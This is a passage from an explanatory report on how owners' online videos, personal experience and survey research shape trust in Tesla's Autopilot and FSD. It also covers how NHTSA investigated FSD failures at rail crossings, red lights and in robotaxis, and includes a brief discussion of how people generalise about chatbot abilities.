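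Neutral coverage may change trust less. In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence and Experience*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues gave 28 young adults two newspaper articles and a video about highly automated driving, followed by 45 minutes in a simulator. The media lowered participants' ratings of comfort and raised their ratings of usability. Average trust rose by 0.26 points among the women and 0.19 among the men on a seven-point scale, which was not significant. One article described risks and limitations while the other described a journalist's growing confidence in a flawless prototype, so their effects may have cancelled out. The sample was also too small to exclude a modest effect, and the study had no control group.

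Most of these results come from questionnaires, and the trust people report may not match their behaviour. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021), 42 participants watched 30 videos of situations in which a driver might have to take over from a system that was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. Some participants started with too much trust and some with too little. Their stated trust quickly came to match the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still depended on their initial trust. Someone who watches a crash video may therefore report less trust in the car but supervise it no better than before.

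Seeing a system make mistakes doesn't always change how much people say they trust it. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly encountered mistakes in a vehicle's explanations of its driving. Their general trust in such vehicles didn't change, though they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. Participants who rated themselves as more expert trusted automated vehicles more from the start (a correlation of 0.58). This may be because they knew more, or because people who like a technology tend to think they understand it.

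Learning a system's limits may not help either. DeGuzman (2023) surveyed drivers and found that, among those who had already used driver assistance, knowing its limitations had no significant effect on trust or on how much they intended to rely on it. DeGuzman then developed training videos about the driver's responsibility as an alternative to listing limitations.

### Guessing what else a chatbot can do

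A chatbot user sees a few answers and has to guess how the model would handle other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function, and measured it with a survey. A respondent first estimated the chance that a language model would answer some question x correctly. The respondent then saw how a model had answered a different question, x′, and could revise the estimate. The belief change is

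Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x),

where b(x) is the first estimate and b(x | x′) the second. The researchers didn't name the model. They drew on 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, gives people little reason to revise their view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change beliefs and used more of those, collecting 18,972 judgements in all. A small language model called BERT, trained to predict these changes, could tell a pair that changed beliefs from one that didn't about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people change their beliefs more often after seeing a wrong answer than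 a right one, with a predicted chance of 46% compared with 32%.

Sensible generalisation can still make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user works out that the first is good for arithmetic and asks it nothing else. The user then sees the second solve a multivariable problem and assumes it can do all mathematics, as a human who solved that problem probably could. If the user asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

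To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight of them. For each question the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will, as estimated by BERT. The first term rewards confidence in right answers and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger α makes errors count for more. Somebody who will use a model only when at least 99% sure of it has an α of 99. After scaling so that the maximum is 1, the smallest-scoring model at the 50% threshold and OpenAI's two models came out as follows:

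| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the lowest threshold and the worst at the highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. However, the reversal is slight, and a gap of 0.013 may be due to chance with a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The reversal may also arise partly because respondents didn't know which model they were judging, so a model that gets more of the first questions right will leave them more optimistic about all the later ones, including those it fails.

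All the models scored low at the 99% threshold, which seems more important than the differences between them. At that threshold nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means they gave those answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. After one demonstration, people evidently can't tell which questions a model will fail.

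Nobody appears to have repeated this measurement with the models of 2025 or 2026. Today's models would get far fewer of the same questions wrong, so a repeat would need harder ones. But their abilities are still uneven in ways that could mislead people, as Li and colleagues found with their variants of the car wash question.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people generalise badly because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right and the average person 67%, but how difficult people found a problem had no relation to whether ChatGPT solved it. The 911 participants who predicted its performance still expected it to do worse on the problems humans found hard. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

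This belief led some people to use AI for everything. In a second experiment, humans solved 78% of a set of easy problems and 23% of a set of hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each set. Participants delegated 60 problems one at a time, saw each result, and then chose who should handle ten more of each kind. The best choice was humans for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a typewriter effect like a commercial chatbot's, 34% of participants chose it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

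The mistake did little harm in this case. Using AI for everything would yield about 13 right answers out of 20, compared with 14 for the best choice and 10 for using humans throughout. The harm would be much greater if the "easy problem" were noticing a pedestrian.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, using pairs of its real answers that parents had rated equally useless. In each pair, one answer was a reasonable error, the kind a person might make by misunderstanding the question. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install one. The other answer was stranger, like a recommendation for baby food. The stranger answers reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, when offered a link to the chatbot or one to parenting articles, 39% of the 454 people who had seen the stranger answers chose the chatbot,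 compared with 49% of the 451 who had seen the reasonable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it.

Absurd errors also make especially shareable screenshots, so a viewer who sees a chatbot fail to count the letters in "strawberry" may draw too broad a conclusion from it. Someone who sees a chatbot solve an olympiad problem may likewise trust it too much with simple tasks. More experience may not correct this quickly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

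### When people see the machine fail

One honest clip could undo much of a system's promotion if viewers gave up on the system as soon as they saw it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found something like this in five studies. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had performed. Before betting on either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, some saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, some their own, some both and some neither.

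The model beat the human forecasters in every study, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and the human's. The model did better in the results shown to 83% of them, yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it. In the four studies that included people who had not seen the model's results, the correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model ranged from 0.12 to 0.38, as implied by the test statistics. Among people who had seen the model do better, the effect was significant in three of those four studies.

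In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen neither the model's forecasting record nor the human one, and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing the human forecasts, which were worse than the model's, did not consistently lower confidence in humans.

Everyone who saw the model's forecasts saw it make mistakes, because nobody can predict a student's exact rank. The forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average. Someone who follows a fan's channel may see no mistakes at all. These results suggest that viewers would react strongly to the failures if the channel showed them, but not that demonstrations in general make people wary.

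Later work limits how far the aversion extends. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is partly compatible with the earlier finding of aversion, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more confident in the model than in the human until they saw it perform. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An FSD owner can correct the car at any moment, and so may tolerate errors that would put off a robotaxi passenger.

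The reaction to generative AI also looks milder. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for a successful diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

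A participant who cared only about expected winnings and expected the observed success rate to continue would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Those bids fall by 20 cents, whereas the actual bids fell by 6. Ten attempts are a small sample, so people with firm expectations would be right to change their bids less. Participants also had to write their own prompts, which may explain some of the low bidding after a nearly perfect record. Still, the drop in bids was small and far from a refusal to use a tool after seeing it err.

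Anthis and colleagues expected failures on the simplest diagrams to do more damage than failures on the most complex ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux's theory would predict. The difference was about one cent and not significant. The failures may have been too ordinary, since a botched three-box diagram is less strange than answering a question about car seats with baby food. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who rarely or never follow AI content may react more to easy failures. If so, the audience for enthusiasts' videos would be less sensitive to these failures than the general public.

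The participants also saw all ten attempts and then a summary with the percentage of errors, whereas people watching clips online almost never know how many attempts were made.

### An experiment on enthusiasts' own videos

No published experiment appears to have measured how the videos enthusiasts post online affect viewers' beliefs or driving. Drivers' own accounts can't establish the effect, because people who already like a car are more likely to look for videos of it.

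A suitable experiment would start with testers who agreed to share recordings of every drive they made on one version of the software, including those they never posted. Researchers would randomly assign people who had not used the system to watch an hour of one of four sets of videos: the clips the testers chose to post, a random sample of all their drives, the posted clips with a statement of how many drives and failures the testers left out, or unrelated videos. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of selection. The third group would show whether viewers can correct for selection when told about it.

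Afterwards, participants would estimate how often the car fails at particular tasks, such as left turns or stopping for pedestrians. The researchers could check these estimates against the complete record, which they couldn't do with answers to a general question about trust. If 10% of all drives included a failure but only 3% of the posted drives did, viewers who assumed the posted drives were typical would estimate a failure rate of 3%.

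Participants would then supervise a simulated Level 2 car that eventually made one of the recorded errors. The researchers would measure how much participants watched the road and how long they took to intervene. A simulator is necessary because it would be wrong to send people onto public roads after showing them material that may make them careless. A second session several weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

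The experiment would need about 175 people in each of its four groups, or 700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. The driving experiments described above that had comparable samples had between 28 and 90 participants. Tesla could run a larger and cheaper version with new owners, whose cars already warn them when they look away. It could show half of them a random sample of drives, including failures, before they first switched FSD on, and then compare how many warnings per hour each half received.

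## What drivers do with what they learn from other owners

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence about real owners comes from interviews and surveys. These depend on drivers' memory and honesty, but many drivers have been frank about how they behave behind the wheel, and some remember where they learned it.

### What Tesla owners described in 2022

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 103 Tesla users between February and June 2022. All of them used Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, which the company intended for highways. About 82% also had FSD Beta, which drove on city streets as well. The researchers recruited participants through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. They were therefore probably keener on the technology than most owners.

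The table gives the number of people who mentioned each behaviour or effect. A dash means the paper gives no count for that system.

| What drivers described | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort than driving manually | 73 | – |
| More effort than driving manually | – | 25 |
| Steering with one hand | 63 | 31 |
| Using the system on roads it was not designed for | 48 | – |
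| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Driving hands-free for longer than the system allows | 21 | 2 |
| Letting the mind wander, or falling asleep | 15 | – |

These figures aren't rates of misuse. The questions were mostly open, so some drivers may have done these things without mentioning them, and others may have mentioned them only as a risk.

Some of the accounts are alarming all the same. One driver had gone 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Another worked on a laptop along a country road until the car entered a small town too fast and a police officer pulled it over. Some of the hands-free drivers had deliberately defeated the car's check that they were holding the wheel. One driver had nodded off on long, empty highways and was a little embarrassed to tell people. (This driver called the system FSD, but the paper discusses the case under Autopilot, perhaps because it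 happened on a highway.)

The drivers described almost the opposite with FSD Beta. They compared using it to babysitting, and one had taken control 43 times on an 11-mile round trip to work. Most of them had both systems, so differences between people can't explain much of the contrast. FSD Beta's frequent mistakes are the natural explanation, but the drivers had also used it for less time (eight months on average, compared with 27 for Autopilot) and mostly on harder roads.

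FSD has changed too much since 2022 for these complaints to show how it drives now. The contrast may still help explain how people behave, because FSD now needs correcting less often, more like the Autopilot of 2022. In the tracker's data for version 14.2, about five drives in six had no disengagement of any kind. Steve Casner expected the danger to be greatest at this stage.

Misunderstanding explains only some of the misuse. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) analysed the same interviews and found that 79% of participants knew Autopilot didn't make the car autonomous. Of the 46 who talked about taking their eyes off the road, at least 24 knew this, even if the 46 included everyone who was wrong or unsure. Some had the habit before they used Autopilot. One driver who answered emails while using it used to read an entire newspaper on a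 phone while driving a Honda Civic.

### What videos contributed

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that online videos of other users running into the system's limits helped people trust it appropriately, while videos that raised unrealistic expectations led to overtrust and misuse at first. This is plausible, but they don't report how many drivers described each effect.

The two participants quoted on the influence of other people were both cautious about FSD. One distrusted it because their husband reported that it had almost killed him in one area. The other was waiting for other people to use it successfully, but testers' videos showed them still struggling.

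A driver in the 2023 paper had seen a Canadian owner's video in which the man kept his hands in his lap. The driver was unimpressed and said, "Clearly, he hasn't experienced the things that I've experienced". A viewer with no experience of FSD would have had less reason to object.

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also counted how often words about trust occurred close to words about various influences. Trust came up near words about experience 97 times and near words such as "YouTube" and "videos" 21 times. But the interviewers had asked whether people's trust had changed "over time", a phrase that was counted as experience, which favoured a higher count for experience. The counts therefore don't show that experience matters nearly five times as much as videos.

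The interviewers also asked which sources, from the owner's manual to YouTube, people had consulted before first using the systems, but neither paper reports the answers. An earlier survey of 1,020 drivers, *Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety* (2019), found that 38% had learned about their car's assistance features by trying them out, 37% from the manual and 28% at the dealership. Other owners' videos weren't an answer option, though some of the 19% who chose "through a website" may have meant them.

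Several later papers, including *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (2025), reuse the Delft interviews, so agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

### Hearing about a failure before meeting it

A more recent set of interviews gives the best evidence that owners teach each other caution. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. Sixteen lived in the United States and one in Canada, and they were 27 to 80 years old. All had used FSD for at least six months, and 15 used it for at least 90% of their driving.

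The researchers found one participant through Reddit, two through Facebook and three through X, and reached the others through direct contact and referrals. Each participant received a $30 gift card for a video interview of 45 to 60 minutes. The questions covered how people had learned to use FSD, how much they trusted it and when they had felt helpless. The first author sorted the answers into psychological, operational and social influences on how well people could supervise the car.

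Ten of the 17 drivers named YouTube as an information source, and one of those ten also named X. Another named only X, and the remaining six gave sources classed as "other" or "self". The drivers relied little on official instruction. One pointed out that FSD comes without an instruction booklet, and another had learned by watching their husband, who had used it since version 10.

Several participants had heard from other users about phantom braking, in which the car brakes for no visible reason, before it happened to them. They had also heard about hesitant merging and particular junctions where the car had trouble. One driver said posts and videos "helped know what to look out for", and Mukherjee and colleagues report that this affected how closely the driver watched the car in certain situations.

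Such warnings can help drivers trust the car more for some tasks than for others, which Lee and See describe as functional specificity. A driver who hears that the car hesitates when merging knows when to be ready, whereas a general warning to stay alert applies equally to every mile and is easy to stop noticing. One participant avoided city streets because FSD made more bad decisions there, and another used it only on a stretch of road where it was known to do well. It is unclear from the interviews whether they had learned this from other people or from their own driving.

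The paper also gives no number more precise than "several", and it had no comparison group of owners who avoided the online communities. The six-month minimum excluded anyone who quickly gave up FSD, including anyone who became overconfident after watching a video and then quit after a near miss. People may also misremember whether they heard about a problem before or after they experienced it themselves.

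Warnings didn't keep everyone attentive, either. One participant had fallen asleep for a few seconds on the highway, and another said a driver could zone out and forget they were driving. Both had named YouTube as a source, but two participants picked at random would both have named it about a third of the time, so this isn't evidence against YouTube. A driver who knows where FSD tends to brake without reason can still doze off on a road where it never has.

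Some owners try to teach caution. TinkerTry's *First Time Using Tesla Full Self-Driving, Beta v10.3.1*, an owner's blog post, urges anyone thinking of trying the software to first watch a safety video by Chuck Cook, the tester who later objected to Tesla's counter for miles without an intervention. The blogger also found it hard to narrate while driving and wouldn't want to do it alone in the car, which suggests that making a video can distract a driver from supervising the software.

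### Trust from one's own miles

Timing can help separate the two sources of trust. On their first day with a system, drivers have no experience of it, so videos, advertising, friends and the system's name influence them most. After some months, they have seen far more of the system in person than on YouTube. One driver told Nordhoff and colleagues that they had trusted Autopilot a little too much at first and had felt like a passenger, until the car hit what was probably road debris and the fright changed that.

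A driver's own trips have a great advantage over videos because nobody has selected them. They also take place on roads the driver will use again. If the system fails often, as FSD Beta did in 2022, a driver can learn to be cautious from a week of commuting.

Personal experience becomes much less useful once failures are rare. A participant in Mukherjee and colleagues' study said FSD drove through familiar intersections the same way 98 times out of 100 and then did something different "out of the blue". At that rate, someone who passes an intersection twice a day has an even chance of seeing nothing odd for 17 days.

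The tracker's figures show the same problem for serious errors. Version 13.2 averaged 444 miles per critical disengagement. Assuming the same rate on every mile, an owner who drives 30 miles a day on FSD would have about a 13% chance of getting through the first month without one. At the June 2026 average of 1,950 miles, the chance is 63%, and a quarter of such owners would get through three months. Their records would be honest, complete and entirely favourable, even though the car still needed someone to prevent a serious error every couple of months.

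Other owners' reports are most valuable for learning about rare failures. Suppose an error occurs once in 100,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once a decade, but 10,000 such drivers would together encounter it about 1,000 times a year. If even a few of them published a clear account, everyone else could learn of a danger they probably would not have discovered in time from their own driving. Reports of uneventful drives add little, because owners already see such drives every day.

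Experience can also increase drivers' confidence in themselves. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched 99 of the Delft interviews for passages about trust and safety. Drivers felt safe in 26 passages about braking, including seven in which the car hadn't braked as they wanted. Two of the drivers explained that they could quickly take over. One kept a foot almost always on the accelerator to override sudden braking.

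That sort of confidence is reasonable while the driver stays ready. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) found that drivers often took over because they expected a failure, before the car had done anything wrong. But readiness takes practice, and drivers get less of it in a more reliable car. One participant in Mukherjee and colleagues' study said takeovers had become less frightening after the first few, and another sometimes switched FSD off "just to stay sharp".

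Drivers can also give the car credit for behaviour they don't understand. A participant in the Delft interviews described Autopilot moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster about ten seconds later. This had happened so often that the driver thought it couldn't be coincidence. The driver may have been right, but someone who has learned that the car's odd manoeuvres usually work out may hesitate before correcting a bad one.

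### Drivers who treat assisted cars as self-driving

Survey results from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggest that owners' videos are not the main cause of overtrust. If they were, overtrust should be worst among Tesla drivers, whose system has attracted so many amateur testers. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, questioned about 200 regular users of each of three Level 2 systems. The share who were comfortable treating their system as self-driving was 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

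With samples of this size, each of the two higher figures could easily be off by seven percentage points, so their order is a little uncertain. But the gap between them and the figure for Nissan's system is far too large to be due to chance.

IIHS's announcement of the results, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), suggests design and marketing as likely reasons. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The name "Autopilot" may also encourage inattention. In an earlier survey of more than 2,000 drivers, reported in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, it stood out among five names for suggesting that drivers could look away and think about other things.

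These findings don't rule out an effect from videos. Age differences may have affected the results, since most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Some Super Cruise users may also have taken "self-driving" to mean hands-free, which their system was. But the survey shows that this attitude can be common without a large audience for owners' tests.

Super Cruise and Autopilot can lock out a driver who keeps ignoring warnings. In the survey, about 40% of their users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some had confused a brief suspension with a lockout, so the true figure is lower. Most users said the attention reminders were helpful, although some had tried to get around them.

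These results are several years old and mostly concern highway systems. FSD handles many more kinds of road, and Tesla has changed how it monitors drivers, so the 42% figure shouldn't be applied to FSD users in 2026.

### Clips of owners asleep or at work

The clips that Lambert collected in August 2026 show much the same behavior that Tesla drivers had described to the Delft researchers four years earlier. In one, a driver is slumped in the seat, apparently asleep, under the caption "The life of a Tesla owner with FSD". Another owner plays a video game all the way to the destination. A third streams live television, which the caption calls "easier than you think", and a fourth reclines in a Cybertruck, typing on a laptop.

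Lambert thinks owners used to hide such things and now post them for attention. The embarrassed driver of 2022 fits this, but the TikTok clip of three men dancing in a moving Tesla is from 2021, so the change is one of degree.

A genuine clip of a driver napping proves that somebody did it at least once and was willing to publish it. Even a staged nap can be dangerous, because a driver who closes their eyes for ten seconds at 60 miles an hour travels 880 feet without seeing the road. The clips also show that a driver could get away with it for as long as the recording lasted, which is useful for a regulator to know.

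Clips of drivers sleeping or playing games while using FSD can't show how common this behaviour is. If a million people used FSD and one in 5,000 posted such a clip each year, there would be 200 new clips a year, which may be enough for the supply to seem "endless", as Lambert calls it, to anyone who searches for them. The true share of drivers who sleep or play games could be much higher, since most of them presumably don't film it. Measuring it would require cabin recordings from a random sample of drives, or Tesla's own records of inattention warnings.

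The clips also don't show that viewers copy them. The drivers of 2022 who slept or worked at the wheel usually said they did so because the system had worked well for a long time, they were tired or the road was empty. A viewer whose own car drives well may do the same for those reasons rather than because of a clip.

A clip could influence a viewer without changing what they believe about the car. Someone who already thinks FSD could drive unsupervised for ten minutes may not let it because doing so seems shameful or because nobody else does it. Seeing many drivers do it cheerfully online weakens both reasons. People in or near the car often have the opposite effect. Nordhoff and De Winter found that drivers sometimes took over because a passenger was uncomfortable, other motorists were angry or the car's behaviour was embarrassing. Online viewers aren't on the road with the driver, so they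 have no such reason to want the driver to take over.

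## Driving failures found by owners and by staged tests

A clip's effect on regulators is easier to trace than its effect on viewers, because NHTSA publishes a short explanation whenever it opens an investigation.

### Rail crossings

In September 2025, NBC News reported that FSD had trouble stopping for trains. NBC spoke to six drivers who had problems at rail crossings, four of whom supplied videos. It also found seven other videos online, dating from June 2023 to August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Electrek (2026) wrote that NBC counted more than 40 reports on social media.

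Other outlets made this evidence sound a little firmer than it was. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' May Fail To Stop At Railroad Crossings* mentioned "40 recorded incidents", which a reader could take to mean 40 recordings. *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn* (Baio, 2025) reported that dozens of owners claimed to have narrowly avoided wrecks. NBC had 11 videos. The owners' other reports may well be accurate, but a forum post can't show whether FSD was on, whether the lights had started flashing, or how close the car was when the driver braked.

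NBC also tried to reproduce the failure, which reporters seldom do with a viral clip. A Model Y owner in Texas had braked because the car did not seem to be stopping for a crossing. When NBC filmed a second attempt, the owner had to brake again, according to SlashGear's *These Tesla Drivers Claim Their 'Full Self Driving' EVs Tried To Drive*. The car was a 2025 model with Tesla's newer hardware, so old equipment can't explain the failure.

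Carscoops pointed out that the crossing arms were not yet halfway down in NBC's test, which might explain why the car had not stopped by itself. It should still have stopped, since drivers must stop for the flashing lights whether or not the arms are down. A bigger problem with the test is that the owner understandably braked, so the recording can't show whether the car would have stopped late or driven onto the tracks.

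In other cases nobody stopped the car in time. An Ohio driver reported that FSD drove through an active crossing arm in 2024 and that the car skidded off the road near an oncoming train. In June 2025 a Tesla in Pennsylvania drove onto the tracks, and a freight train hit it minutes after the occupants got out.

On 29 September 2025, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to open a formal investigation. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2025) cited NBC's six drivers and the Ohio crash but reported no new incidents. They complained that the agency had so far only acknowledged the problem and contacted Tesla. They also wanted NHTSA to restrict FSD to the road and weather conditions it was designed for and to make Tesla rename it.

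Eight days later NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The senators may not have prompted it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the case, doesn't mention them, and it describes earlier work with the police in Maryland that probably took longer than eight days. It is mainly about red lights and wrong lanes, and mentions rail crossings only once, as one of the places where similar violations might occur.

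Failures at rail crossings became more prominent in December, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) includes rail-crossing violations in its definition of the alleged defect and requires Tesla to state whether each incident in its records happened at a crossing. NBC had to rely on drivers who spoke to reporters or posted online, whereas Tesla had to search its own records and could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day if it failed to respond fully.

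Electrek reported more failures in 2026. In March, a Tesla drove through lowered barriers in West Covina, California, and braked only after the impact. In April, a Texas owner's car broke through a gate seconds before a train arrived. When it published the story, Electrek could not confirm which version of FSD the California car was running.

In a better-documented incident in August, motoring journalist Lei Xing posted footage of a Tesla approaching a rail crossing at 9 mph with its self-driving indicator on and the signals flashing. The car slowed, then started to cross as the train came, and Lei braked. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* that Lei confirmed the software version as 14.3.7, the newest at the time. Together with the videos from 2023, this suggests that the problem has persisted through several major versions.

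Lambert calls crossings one of FSD's most consistent failure modes. The failures clearly recur, but nobody has published how many crossings FSD stopped at properly, so the car might fail at one active crossing in 50 or one in 50,000.

### The first robotaxi passengers

Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla invited passengers, including Rob Maurer, a shareholder who had hosted a podcast about the company for years. Maurer's video shows a car starting a left turn, abandoning it and continuing on the wrong side of a double yellow line. Other passengers filmed cars exceeding the speed limit.

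The next day, NHTSA said it knew of the incidents and had contacted Tesla for more information. The first of NBC's rail-crossing videos was more than two years old when the agency publicly acknowledged the problem.

NHTSA had been asking Tesla about its plans for the robotaxis since May, so they were already under scrutiny. But the videos were also unusually good evidence. The public knew where the cars were, when the service had started and which company was operating them. The passengers were free to film and could not take over, so a nervous owner could not have intervened too early, although the observer could still intervene. Enthusiasts' loyalty normally makes their videos less reliable, but it makes embarrassing ones more convincing, because no one could plausibly accuse someone like Maurer of wanting Tesla to fail.

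The selection effect was probably weaker too. There were so few cars and so many passengers filming that a large share of the first day's rides must have ended up online. Tesla did not publish the total number of rides, which would have let people roughly estimate the error rate.

One of the rail-crossing videos also came from Tesla's robotaxi service. In July 2025 a test rider said a Tesla employee in the front seat had to intervene at a crossing.

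The complaint about speed came up again on 23 September 2026, when NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast through active school zones. The petition linked to three videos as evidence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, based on one complaint and three social media reports. The complaint appears to be the petition itself, so there may be only three incidents.

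Anyone can petition NHTSA, which then has to decide whether to investigate, so opening a file doesn't mean that the agency found the videos convincing. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline for that decision at about 21 January 2027. The file lists roughly 1,000 vehicles in the fleet, whereas volunteers had counted only a few dozen active ones in June. The difference matters because three videos from 50 active cars would be more worrying than three from 1,000. Tesla had added cars since June, but Lambert suspects that NHTSA counted every car Tesla had registered for the service, including some that were not carrying passengers.

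### Red lights and wrong lanes

PE25012 covers all Teslas that have had FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. When it opened on 7 October 2025, NHTSA had 58 reports. Forty-four were complaints that people had sent to the agency, and the other 14 were media reports and crash reports from Tesla. (A standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was in use.) The reports fell mostly into these groups:

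| What FSD allegedly did | Complaints | Tesla's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, failed to stop fully or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered, or tried to enter, lanes for oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 58 only by coincidence, because some reports appear in more than one row and at least two complaints appear in none.

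Complaints made up three quarters of the reports but described only three of the 14 crashes. The agency learned of the other 11 crashes, which injured 18 people, from Tesla's mandatory reports or the media. Nobody had died in any of the 58 incidents. Owners were therefore very useful for finding violations that ended harmlessly, often because somebody took over, but the agency would have missed most of the injuries if it had relied on complaints alone.

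A complaint is also more useful to investigators than a clip of the same event. The agency's form has fields for the vehicle's identification number and the date, so its staff can contact the owner and ask Tesla for that car's data. An anonymous video may not even show the street. The December request lists 62 complaints by number and cites four media reports, from *MotorTrend*, *Business Insider*, *Forbes* and The Cool Down. At least two of those reports describe journalists' own test drives. The request cites neither NBC's story about trains nor any video posted directly by an owner.

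### The junction in Joppa

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After consulting the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable.

A rough calculation shows why the location matters. The United States has about 300,000 intersections with traffic lights. Suppose the 25 red-light reports in the table were independent and each was equally likely to come from any intersection. There are 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 ways to pair the reports, and each pair has a 1 in 300,000 chance of sharing an intersection, so the chance of any match is about 1 in 1,000. Teslas don't use all intersections equally, but even if they used only 10,000 of them, the chance would be about 3%.

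So something about Joppa was probably causing the failures. The lights might have been in an unusual position, or the car's map might have been wrong. Local police may also have taken more interest in such incidents than police elsewhere, which would explain why the reports reached NHTSA but not why cars kept running the same light.

The repetition makes this a failure mode rather than a set of anecdotes, because an investigator can drive through the intersection with the same software and see whether the car goes on red. Enthusiasts do much the same when they return to a difficult junction after every update.

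NHTSA says Tesla has since acted to address the problem at Joppa, but doesn't say what Tesla changed. If Tesla corrected the map for that intersection, others with a similar layout could still cause the same error. If it changed how the car handles red lights in general, the fix might have helped everywhere. A driver who goes back to Joppa and finds that the car now stops can't tell which change Tesla made.

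### Why 58 reports don't give a failure rate

Fifty-eight reports among 2.9 million vehicles is about one report for every 50,000 vehicles. This rate is almost useless for estimating how often FSD breaks traffic laws.

The numerator of 44 complaints is far too small, because most people who brake in time never write to a regulator. If one in ten of them did, the complaints would represent 440 incidents, and if one in 10,000 did, 440,000. The file doesn't show which is closer, but the volunteers' tracker records a critical disengagement every few hundred or few thousand miles, which suggests that complaints capture a tiny fraction of incidents. Some complaints could also be wrong, for example if the driver had switched FSD off without noticing.

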